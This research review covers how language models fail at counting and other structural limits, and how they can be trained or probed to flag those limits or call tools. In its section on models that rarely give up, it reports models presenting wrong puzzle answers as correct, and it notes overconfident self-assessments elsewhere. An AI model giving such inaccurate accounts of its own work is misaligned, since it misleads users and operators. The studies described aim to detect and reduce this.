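Lists of different items separate the possible causes more clearly. The September 2026 study *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. All seven did better on random strings than on common words, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against the number of tokens as the cause of the errors.

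The wrong answers are harder still to explain by how much text the model has to read. On common words, Qwen2.5 32B was right every time with 10 items and 5% of the time with 11, where it tended to answer "12". Across all the lists, several models did much better on even lengths, but others didn't:

| Model | Accuracy on 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on 11, 13 and 15 | Most common wrong answers |
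|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | +40 points | 12, 14, 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 points | 10, 11, 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 points (could be chance) | 11, 8, 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 points | 11, 10, 12 |

For Qwen2.5 32B on common words, accuracy differed by 77 points between even and odd list lengths. A gap that large is possible only if accuracy recovered after collapsing at 11 items. Attention dispersion can't produce that recovery, because it should make accuracy fall steadily as lists get longer.

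The gap also changed even though the architecture and tokenizer stayed the same. It was 47 points in the base version of Qwen2.5 32B, before the training that turned it into a chatbot. Developers should therefore repeat the test after each stage of training.

Listing the items before giving the total removed nearly all the errors in the three models tested this way. That seems to conflict with Dai and Fan's result on reasoning, but these lists had at most 15 items, and each item had a name the model could write next to its number.

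### Ways to misread the results

A longer list has both more items and more tokens, so a test that only adds items can't show which one matters. Dai and Fan's encodings vary the two separately. For a given model, tokens per item accounted for about 1% of the variance in log capacity across the 176 scans. In the six open models, using spaces instead of commas halved the tokens per item, yet capacity fell in all six.

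A low output limit can also make a model appear unable to count. When Dai and Fan limited Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 128 output tokens, it started counting in prose, reached the limit before finishing, and appeared to fail at 39 to 65 items, depending on the answer format. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its measured capacity was between 320 and 424 items. Even that limit was too low for some reasoning models. Dai and Fan raised it fourfold for 16 of them, and only six then failed because of wrong answers. For the other ten, the test still gives only a minimum capacity.

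Format errors can have the same effect. The open model gpt-oss-20b had a capacity of 32 when it gave the full number. When asked for only the last digit, it answered "0" at 53 of 70 lengths, and its apparent capacity dropped to 8. In another case, a provider's server returned errors that the testing software could have recorded as empty answers. A tester should log wrong numbers, missing numbers, cut-off replies and server errors separately, and read a sample of each.

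A single scan can suggest an effect that isn't there. Dai and Fan had two models count while also applying a rule to a row of digits. In one scan each, this appeared to reduce capacity by 36% in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 28% in Claude Sonnet 5. Over five scans, Gemini's average was 8% higher than when it only counted, and Claude's was 8% lower. Two scans of the same model can differ by 20–30%, so one scan isn't enough to rank models with similar capacities.

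Explanations are also easy to fit to results afterwards. In May 2026, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* suggested that a model has a limited supply of internal states and uses them up like someone counting on their fingers. A later version instead hypothesizes that counting measures "task modeling", the ability to keep a running summary of a whole task. The abrupt collapse fits both ideas, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

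A formula can make this kind of fitting look like prediction. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, describes a limit on reasoning depth that can be calculated before deployment from the number of layers L and the embedding width d:

2.74 × ln L × √(ln d)

Guo measured 12 models on three tasks and fitted the constant 2.74 to those same 36 results. The accompanying theorem gives an upper bound that grows in proportion to L, but Guo switched to the logarithm of L because it matched the measurements better. Some of the printed predictions don't follow from the formula. For GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and a width of 768, the formula gives about 17.5, but the thesis lists 19.5, which is closer to the measured values of 19 and 20.

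The list-counting study did include one prediction made in advance, and it failed. Weakening and reversing the output of one late layer had corrected 20–25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B. The guess was that this worked when a model's wrong answers were concentrated on a few numbers. Mistral Small 24B's wrong answers were more spread out, so the predicted effect was almost zero, but the intervention corrected 28% of the errors.

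Guo's formula could be tested in a similar way. For Gemma 4 31B, which has 60 layers and a width of 5,376, the formula gives a limit of about 33 steps. A tester could publish that limit, the tasks and the scoring rules before running the model.

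## Teaching a model to flag its limits or call a tool

No test before release can cover every prompt that users will write, so it would help if a deployed model could recognize a task it is about to fail and either say so or pass the task to a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine. Models do this poorly by default, although their internal vectors often contain warning signs.

### Can models predict their own success?

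Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve.

A model can be overconfident and still be good at telling tasks apart. The usual measure of the second ability is *AUC*, short for "area under the curve" and also written AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure:

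AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model estimates its chance of success on five tasks. It solves the three it gave 95%, 90% and 80%, and fails the two it gave 85% and 70%. Of the six pairs of a success and a failure, only one is in the wrong order (80% against 85%), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. But the model is overconfident, because its average estimate is 84% and it solved only 60% of the tasks. An operator could correct for that by trusting only estimates of 90% or more. A low AUC can't be corrected this way, because the estimates don't contain the information needed to separate successes from failures.

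Newer and larger models generally didn't have a higher AUC than older ones. Claude models were the exception, improving with each step up in general ability, though most still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models. The study's newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't cover the frontier models of late 2026.

In a second experiment, the models received nine coding contracts one after another. Each contract paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure, and Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that a model would fail about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the offers and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. But Sonnet's AUC didn't improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at choosing which contracts to accept. Every model's decisions were roughly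 rational given its estimates of its chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

Working on a task didn't reliably improve models' predictions of success either. On 500 longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models predicted success significantly better after submitting their answer than after the first step, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

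*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, since the more advanced of the 18 models tested scored higher overall. But the overall score also covers skills such as reading social cues, and most models fell well short of human participants at judging their own thinking. One part of the benchmark gives credit whenever a model fails a question and says that it doesn't know how to solve it. On very hard questions, a model that gets 10% right and always says it doesn't know how to solve them would score 90% without any self-knowledge.

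Ranking questions by difficulty avoids that problem. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) gave models four exam questions at a time, with the answers, and asked them to sort the questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. The true order put correct answers before wrong ones, and short answers before long ones. Larger models ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly and smaller models about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and their non-reasoning counterparts 68.7%.

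### Does a model have inside information?

A model might have *privileged access* to its own behaviour, meaning information that no outside observer could get from examples. Binder, Chua and colleagues devised the standard test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to predict features of its own answers, such as whether a number it gave would be even, and trained GPT-4o on the same kind of data about Llama. Llama predicted its own behaviour with a 17% accuracy advantage over GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was the stronger model.

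The advantage appeared only on simple tasks. The models struggled to predict anything that depended on a long output, such as a story, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks. Binder and colleagues also discuss the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If a model received many corrections on such problems in training, an observer with the same data could reach the same conclusion. The statement would then not show introspection, though it would be just as useful to an operator.

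Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model is bound to resemble itself more than it resembles any other model. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, comparing the answers each model gave about sentences with the probabilities it assigned to them. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this pattern predicted.

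Results from 2026 still disagree on whether a model is better than other models at explaining or predicting its own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) partly reconciles these results by suggesting that a model can be good at modelling itself because it uses the same learned concepts to predict its behaviour as to produce it, without observing its own processing.

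An operator can avoid much of this dispute. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own results on behavioural evaluations. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.04 when they had only an abstract description of the evaluation, 0.19 when they also had their own measured history, and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same histories, reached 0.28. A record of past results therefore adds information, and a separate program can use it at least as well as the model can.

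### When there is no doubt to detect

When a model lacks a fact, its outputs may show uncertainty. If it hasn't learned when a minor treaty was signed, it may spread its probability over many years, and eight runs could produce eight different dates. A program can detect that disagreement without having the right answer.

A structural limit may leave no such trace. Qwen2.5 32B tended to answer "12" for lists of eleven common words, and several small models answered "1" to most letter-counting questions. Repeated runs would mostly give the same wrong number, so a check for disagreement would not detect the error.

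Looking for surprising text in the prompt has a similar weakness. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, predicted errors before the model answered, using measures such as *surprisal*:

surprisal(t) = −log₂ P(t given the text before it)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Mi and colleagues found that these measures helped predict which idioms, metaphors and similar expressions a model would misread. They didn't test structural limits, and their results may not transfer to limits such as counting. In a list of 300 identical items, each new item is almost perfectly predictable, so surprisal would be low throughout a prompt that the model gets wrong.

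Some structural failures do raise a model's uncertainty. For example, detectors find under-trained tokens by looking for high entropy. A model's hidden vectors can also contain information missing from its answer, such as the correct letter count when the model gives a wrong one. So a failure may be detectable even when the output shows no uncertainty.

A structural limit is also convenient because it applies to a class of tasks that someone can describe. A model that has learned to send products of long numbers to a calculator doesn't have to sense that it is about to get a particular one wrong. Models already follow rules of this kind. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trained text-only models to judge which tasks they could do, and filtered out tasks involving images or video partly because the models were already well aware that they couldn't do them.

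Counting suits such a rule. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) concludes that counting errors come mainly from tokenization, position encoding and training data rather than from the question's wording. The rule could therefore cover every counting request, with the threshold safely below the counting capacity that Dai and Fan measured.

### Models that rarely give up

Models that haven't been trained on their limits tend to keep going when they reach those limits. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Quit* with Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, the player can use 3, 5 and 7 to make 26 with 3 × 7 + 5. The prompt contains all the necessary information, so a failure can't be due to a missing fact.

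Five open models, ranging from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V3.2, received puzzles with three to eight numbers. With ordinary prompts, the models almost never gave up, even though Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles wrong. Telling the models to admit when a puzzle was beyond them eliminated less than 20% of the hopeless attempts on the hardest puzzles, and gpt-oss-120b still never gave up.

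Most failures, between 57% and 68% depending on the difficulty, were plausible derivations with a hidden mistake, such as using a number twice. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 presented an expression as equal to 0.3 when its value was 0.6. Such answers can also be longer. Qwen3-32B wrote two to three times as many tokens when it answered puzzles it usually failed as when it rightly declined.

Guan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. Ordinary training gives a refusal the same low reward as a wrong answer, so guessing costs nothing. Their method, CaRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is

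p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive only when p is more than one half, so the reward scheme determines how sure the model should be before it answers. They also tried a reward of 0.5 for refusing, which raises the break-even point to 75%. A bank or a hospital might want a higher break-even point.

The rewards alone weren't enough, because a model that never refuses produces no refusals to reward. Guan and colleagues therefore rewrote each failed attempt. They kept the reasoning, replaced the final answer with an admission of failure and a short summary of progress, and gave this version a reward of 0, compared with −1 for the original.

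The training set had 1,000 puzzles of each size (four, six and eight numbers). After training, the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing fell from 65.5% to 7.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% in Qwen3-14B. A model that never refuses scores 100% on this measure, so the untrained models must have refused some puzzles here, unlike in the first experiment. A model that refuses everything would score 0%, so accuracy matters too, and Guan and colleagues report that it held up.

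Countdown tests something closer to a structural limit than a test of facts does, but it doesn't isolate one. The models could reason at length, and a thorough search through the combinations would solve any of these puzzles. Their failures probably came from a mixture of weak search, arithmetic errors and limited output length.

Kale and Dhami's training is less directly related to structural limits. Each model generated tasks that it classed as feasible or infeasible, then judged each task eight times. The reward was the share of judgments that agreed with the majority. On SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, F1 scores rose from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 62.2 to 68.3 for Qwen2.5 7B.

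That reward doesn't depend on whether the model can do the task. A model that in all eight of its answers rated itself able to multiply twelve-digit numbers unaided would receive the full reward, even if it couldn't. The method can make a model's self-assessments more consistent, but for structural limits they also have to be compared with test results.

### Reading the hidden state before the answer

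A probe makes that comparison without changing the model. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested one on Qwen3-4B and 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench:

1. Run the prompt through the model once and save the vector h at the last token, before the model has written anything. It has 2,560 entries.
2. Let the model write its program, run the tests, and label the task as passed or failed.
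3. Compress the vectors and fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the entries into a probability of success, 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).
4. Fit it on 80% of the tasks, test it on the rest, and repeat with 50 random splits.

The average AUC was 0.88. Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so a probe could do well just by measuring length. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt reached an AUC of 0.66. Di Cicco then fitted a straight line between prompt length and each of the 2,560 entries and subtracted the line's prediction to remove the linear effect of length. The AUC was still 0.84.

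The probe may still have learned to recognize problems that look hard rather than to detect the model's own limits. Di Cicco also capped each program at 1,024 tokens, so some programs may have failed because they were cut off. The study covers one small model, and programming depends on both knowledge and skill, so it is weak evidence about structural limits in particular.

The usefulness of a flag with an AUC of 0.88 depends on how often the model fails. Such a flag could, for instance, catch 80% of failures while wrongly flagging 20% of successes. In Di Cicco's tasks the model failed 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 tasks, the flag would catch 480 failures and raise 80 false alarms, so about 86% of its warnings would be right. If the model failed only 2% of the time, the flag would catch 16 failures and raise 196 false alarms, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right.

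Warning a model before it attempts a task can help more than giving it feedback afterward. When a program written by Qwen3-4B failed, Di Cicco showed the model the error message and let it try again, up to four more times. It repaired only 20 of its 266 failed programs.

### Calling tools too often

An operator could avoid flags altogether by sending everything to a tool, but needless calls take time and money, and they can make answers worse. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured this on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. They counted a problem as easy for a model if it was right in at least half of eight attempts without tools, then offered it tools and let it decide:

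| Model | Calls per easy problem | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 98.0% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 99.3% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 88.6% | 39.4% |

Part of the drop is probably a selection effect. The same attempts seem to have been used both to classify problems as easy and to measure accuracy without tools, so lucky runs inflate that accuracy. A second round without tools would also have scored a little lower. But luck can't explain Llama 3.2 3B's 49-point drop. On hard problems, tools raised Gemini's accuracy from 11.9% to 62.9%.

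How often a model called a tool also had little to do with whether it needed one. Zeng and colleagues ran each problem 1,024 times without tools to measure how reliably a model could solve it. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time, and often made none on problems it nearly always got wrong. An operator therefore can't rely on the presence or absence of a tool call to tell whether the model has reached its limit.

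Training can create this habit. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it also reinforces needless calls in successful attempts. Zeng and colleagues changed the reward to account for efficiency and cut tool calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers that used few calls over correct answers that used many. Its tool use fell by 82.8% and its accuracy rose by 3%.

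### Deciding when a tool is needed

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool that separates three reasons for needing help:

| Reason | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 20 + 20 | The number of ways to choose 40 items from 80 |
| Knowledge | The capital of France | The year of a treaty that the researchers invented |
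| Execution | The output of `print(2+3)` | The output of a program with 20 rounds of calculation |

The scale and execution tasks come closest to testing structural limits. The model has learned the procedure and has all the data, but the numbers or the chain of steps may be too long for it. The hard knowledge tasks test only for missing facts.

By default, the six Qwen and Llama models in the study called tools too often. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling a model that tools were expensive reduced its calls, including necessary ones. Asking the Llama models to reason first about whether they needed a tool led them to describe the call without making it, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

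Sun and colleagues then trained a probe on 900 tasks, labelling each by whether the model failed it without tools. Its input was every layer's vector at the last prompt token. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe reached an AUC between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. When trained on only 90 labelled tasks, it still reached at least 0.81, so an operator could build such a probe in an afternoon.

To act on the prediction, they started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" and let the model continue. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

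| Setting | Accuracy | Tool calls on 2,250 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 93.7% | 2,211 |
| Told that tools are expensive | 77.3% | 1,020 |
| Probe and opening sentence | 92.4% | 1,227 |

It worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B, which often ignored the opening sentence, and whose accuracy fell by almost ten points.

Asking the model was not much worse than reading its vectors. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools and used the probability of "no" as the signal. This gave 87.1% accuracy at about 0.76 tool calls per task, while the probe reached 90.4% with the same number of calls. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples of good decisions didn't reduce its calls.

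Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need tools. Their evidence shows that a trained probe can extract this information, but as with letter counts, that doesn't mean the model uses it. The probe may also be partly picking up surface difficulty. A second probe, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, reached 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.456 for the original probe.

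Surface cues complicate studies of self-knowledge, but they may be exactly what an operator wants for flagging a structural limit. The number of digits in a multiplication, for example, is a surface feature and also a good reason to use a calculator.

### Building the decision into training

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, train the model itself to make the decision. Their method is called CARL and is unrelated to Guan and colleagues' CaRL. It adds a *value function*, V, which estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct given the text so far. Each step then gets credit for how much it changed that chance:

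credit = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

For the last step, the actual result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) replaces the first term. Suppose V starts at 0.3, a search raises it to 0.8, a careless summary of the results lowers it to 0.6, and the final answer is correct. The search gets +0.5, the summary −0.2 and the answer +0.4. If V starts at 0.95, a search can raise it by at most 0.05, so training does little to encourage searching on that question.

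V learns from the model's own successes and failures, so it reflects what that model can do. Kumar and colleagues counted a question as answerable without tools if the model got it right at least once in five attempts. Before the first step, V separated these questions from the rest with an AUC of 0.93 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.85 in a 3-billion-parameter one.

On the answerable questions, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with CARL used a tool 38.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the same model trained with Search-R1, an earlier method. It also answered more of those questions correctly, 87.0% against 77.2%. When a question did need a tool, the CARL model used one 97.8% of the time. The definition of "answerable" is generous because it includes questions the model gets right only once in five attempts. A model has good reason to look those up, so some of the calls counted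 as needless may have been sensible.

CARL mainly tests knowledge. The comparison of needless tool calls covers about 370 questions from three sets that require looking up facts. The training data also included GSM8K, but the larger model could already solve 97% of those problems unaided, so its training included few calculations it could not do.

### Will the flag work on something new?

A flag trained on one kind of task is most valuable if it also works on others. This table shows what each study can contribute to that question:

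| Study | Kind of limit | Test on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Di Cicco | Programming, mixed causes | None |
| Guan and colleagues | Puzzle solving, no facts needed | Sudoku |
| Kale and Dhami | Mostly knowledge and answerability | SelfAware questions |
| Sun and colleagues | Scale, knowledge and execution | Held-out environments, search questions |
| Kumar and colleagues | Mostly knowledge | Financial tables, longer chains of facts |

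The results are encouraging but weaker than they look. Sun and colleagues trained probes on three of the five environments of each kind and got results close to those of the full probe. But they tested these probes on all five together, so most of the test tasks came from environments used in training. The When2Tool probe's AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80 when it was applied, without retraining, to six sets of search questions, which mostly test facts.

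CARL did well on both of its new test sets. On MuSiQue, which requires chains of up to four facts, it scored 30.4%, against 22.1% for Search-R1. But the base model could answer only 7% of the MuSiQue questions and 9% of the financial ones without tools. Always calling a tool would have been right for more than nine questions in ten, so these sets hardly test the decision of whether to call one.

None of the studies trained a flag on short inputs and tested it on longer versions of the same task. Guan and colleagues used the same three puzzle sizes for training and testing, and When2Tool uses the same difficulty levels for both. This is the most important gap for structural limits, because so many of them depend on length. Testing this would take few resources. Someone could train a probe on products of up to six digits, record its predictions for seven to twelve digits, and then run the model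 to check them.

A probe that has learned to respond to length should flag longer numbers more often, which would help if failures become more common as numbers get longer. It would do worse where accuracy rises and falls with length, as it did for sums whose lengths were divisible by three. The probe also depends on the model's own vectors, which may represent length poorly beyond the training range.

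An ordinary program placed in front of the model avoids both problems. It can count the digits in a request exactly, compare the count with a limit measured in advance, and send the original text to the right tool. It can also follow an irregular pattern if someone has measured one. However, it catches only the kinds of task that someone thought to include, and it needs new measurements whenever the model changes.
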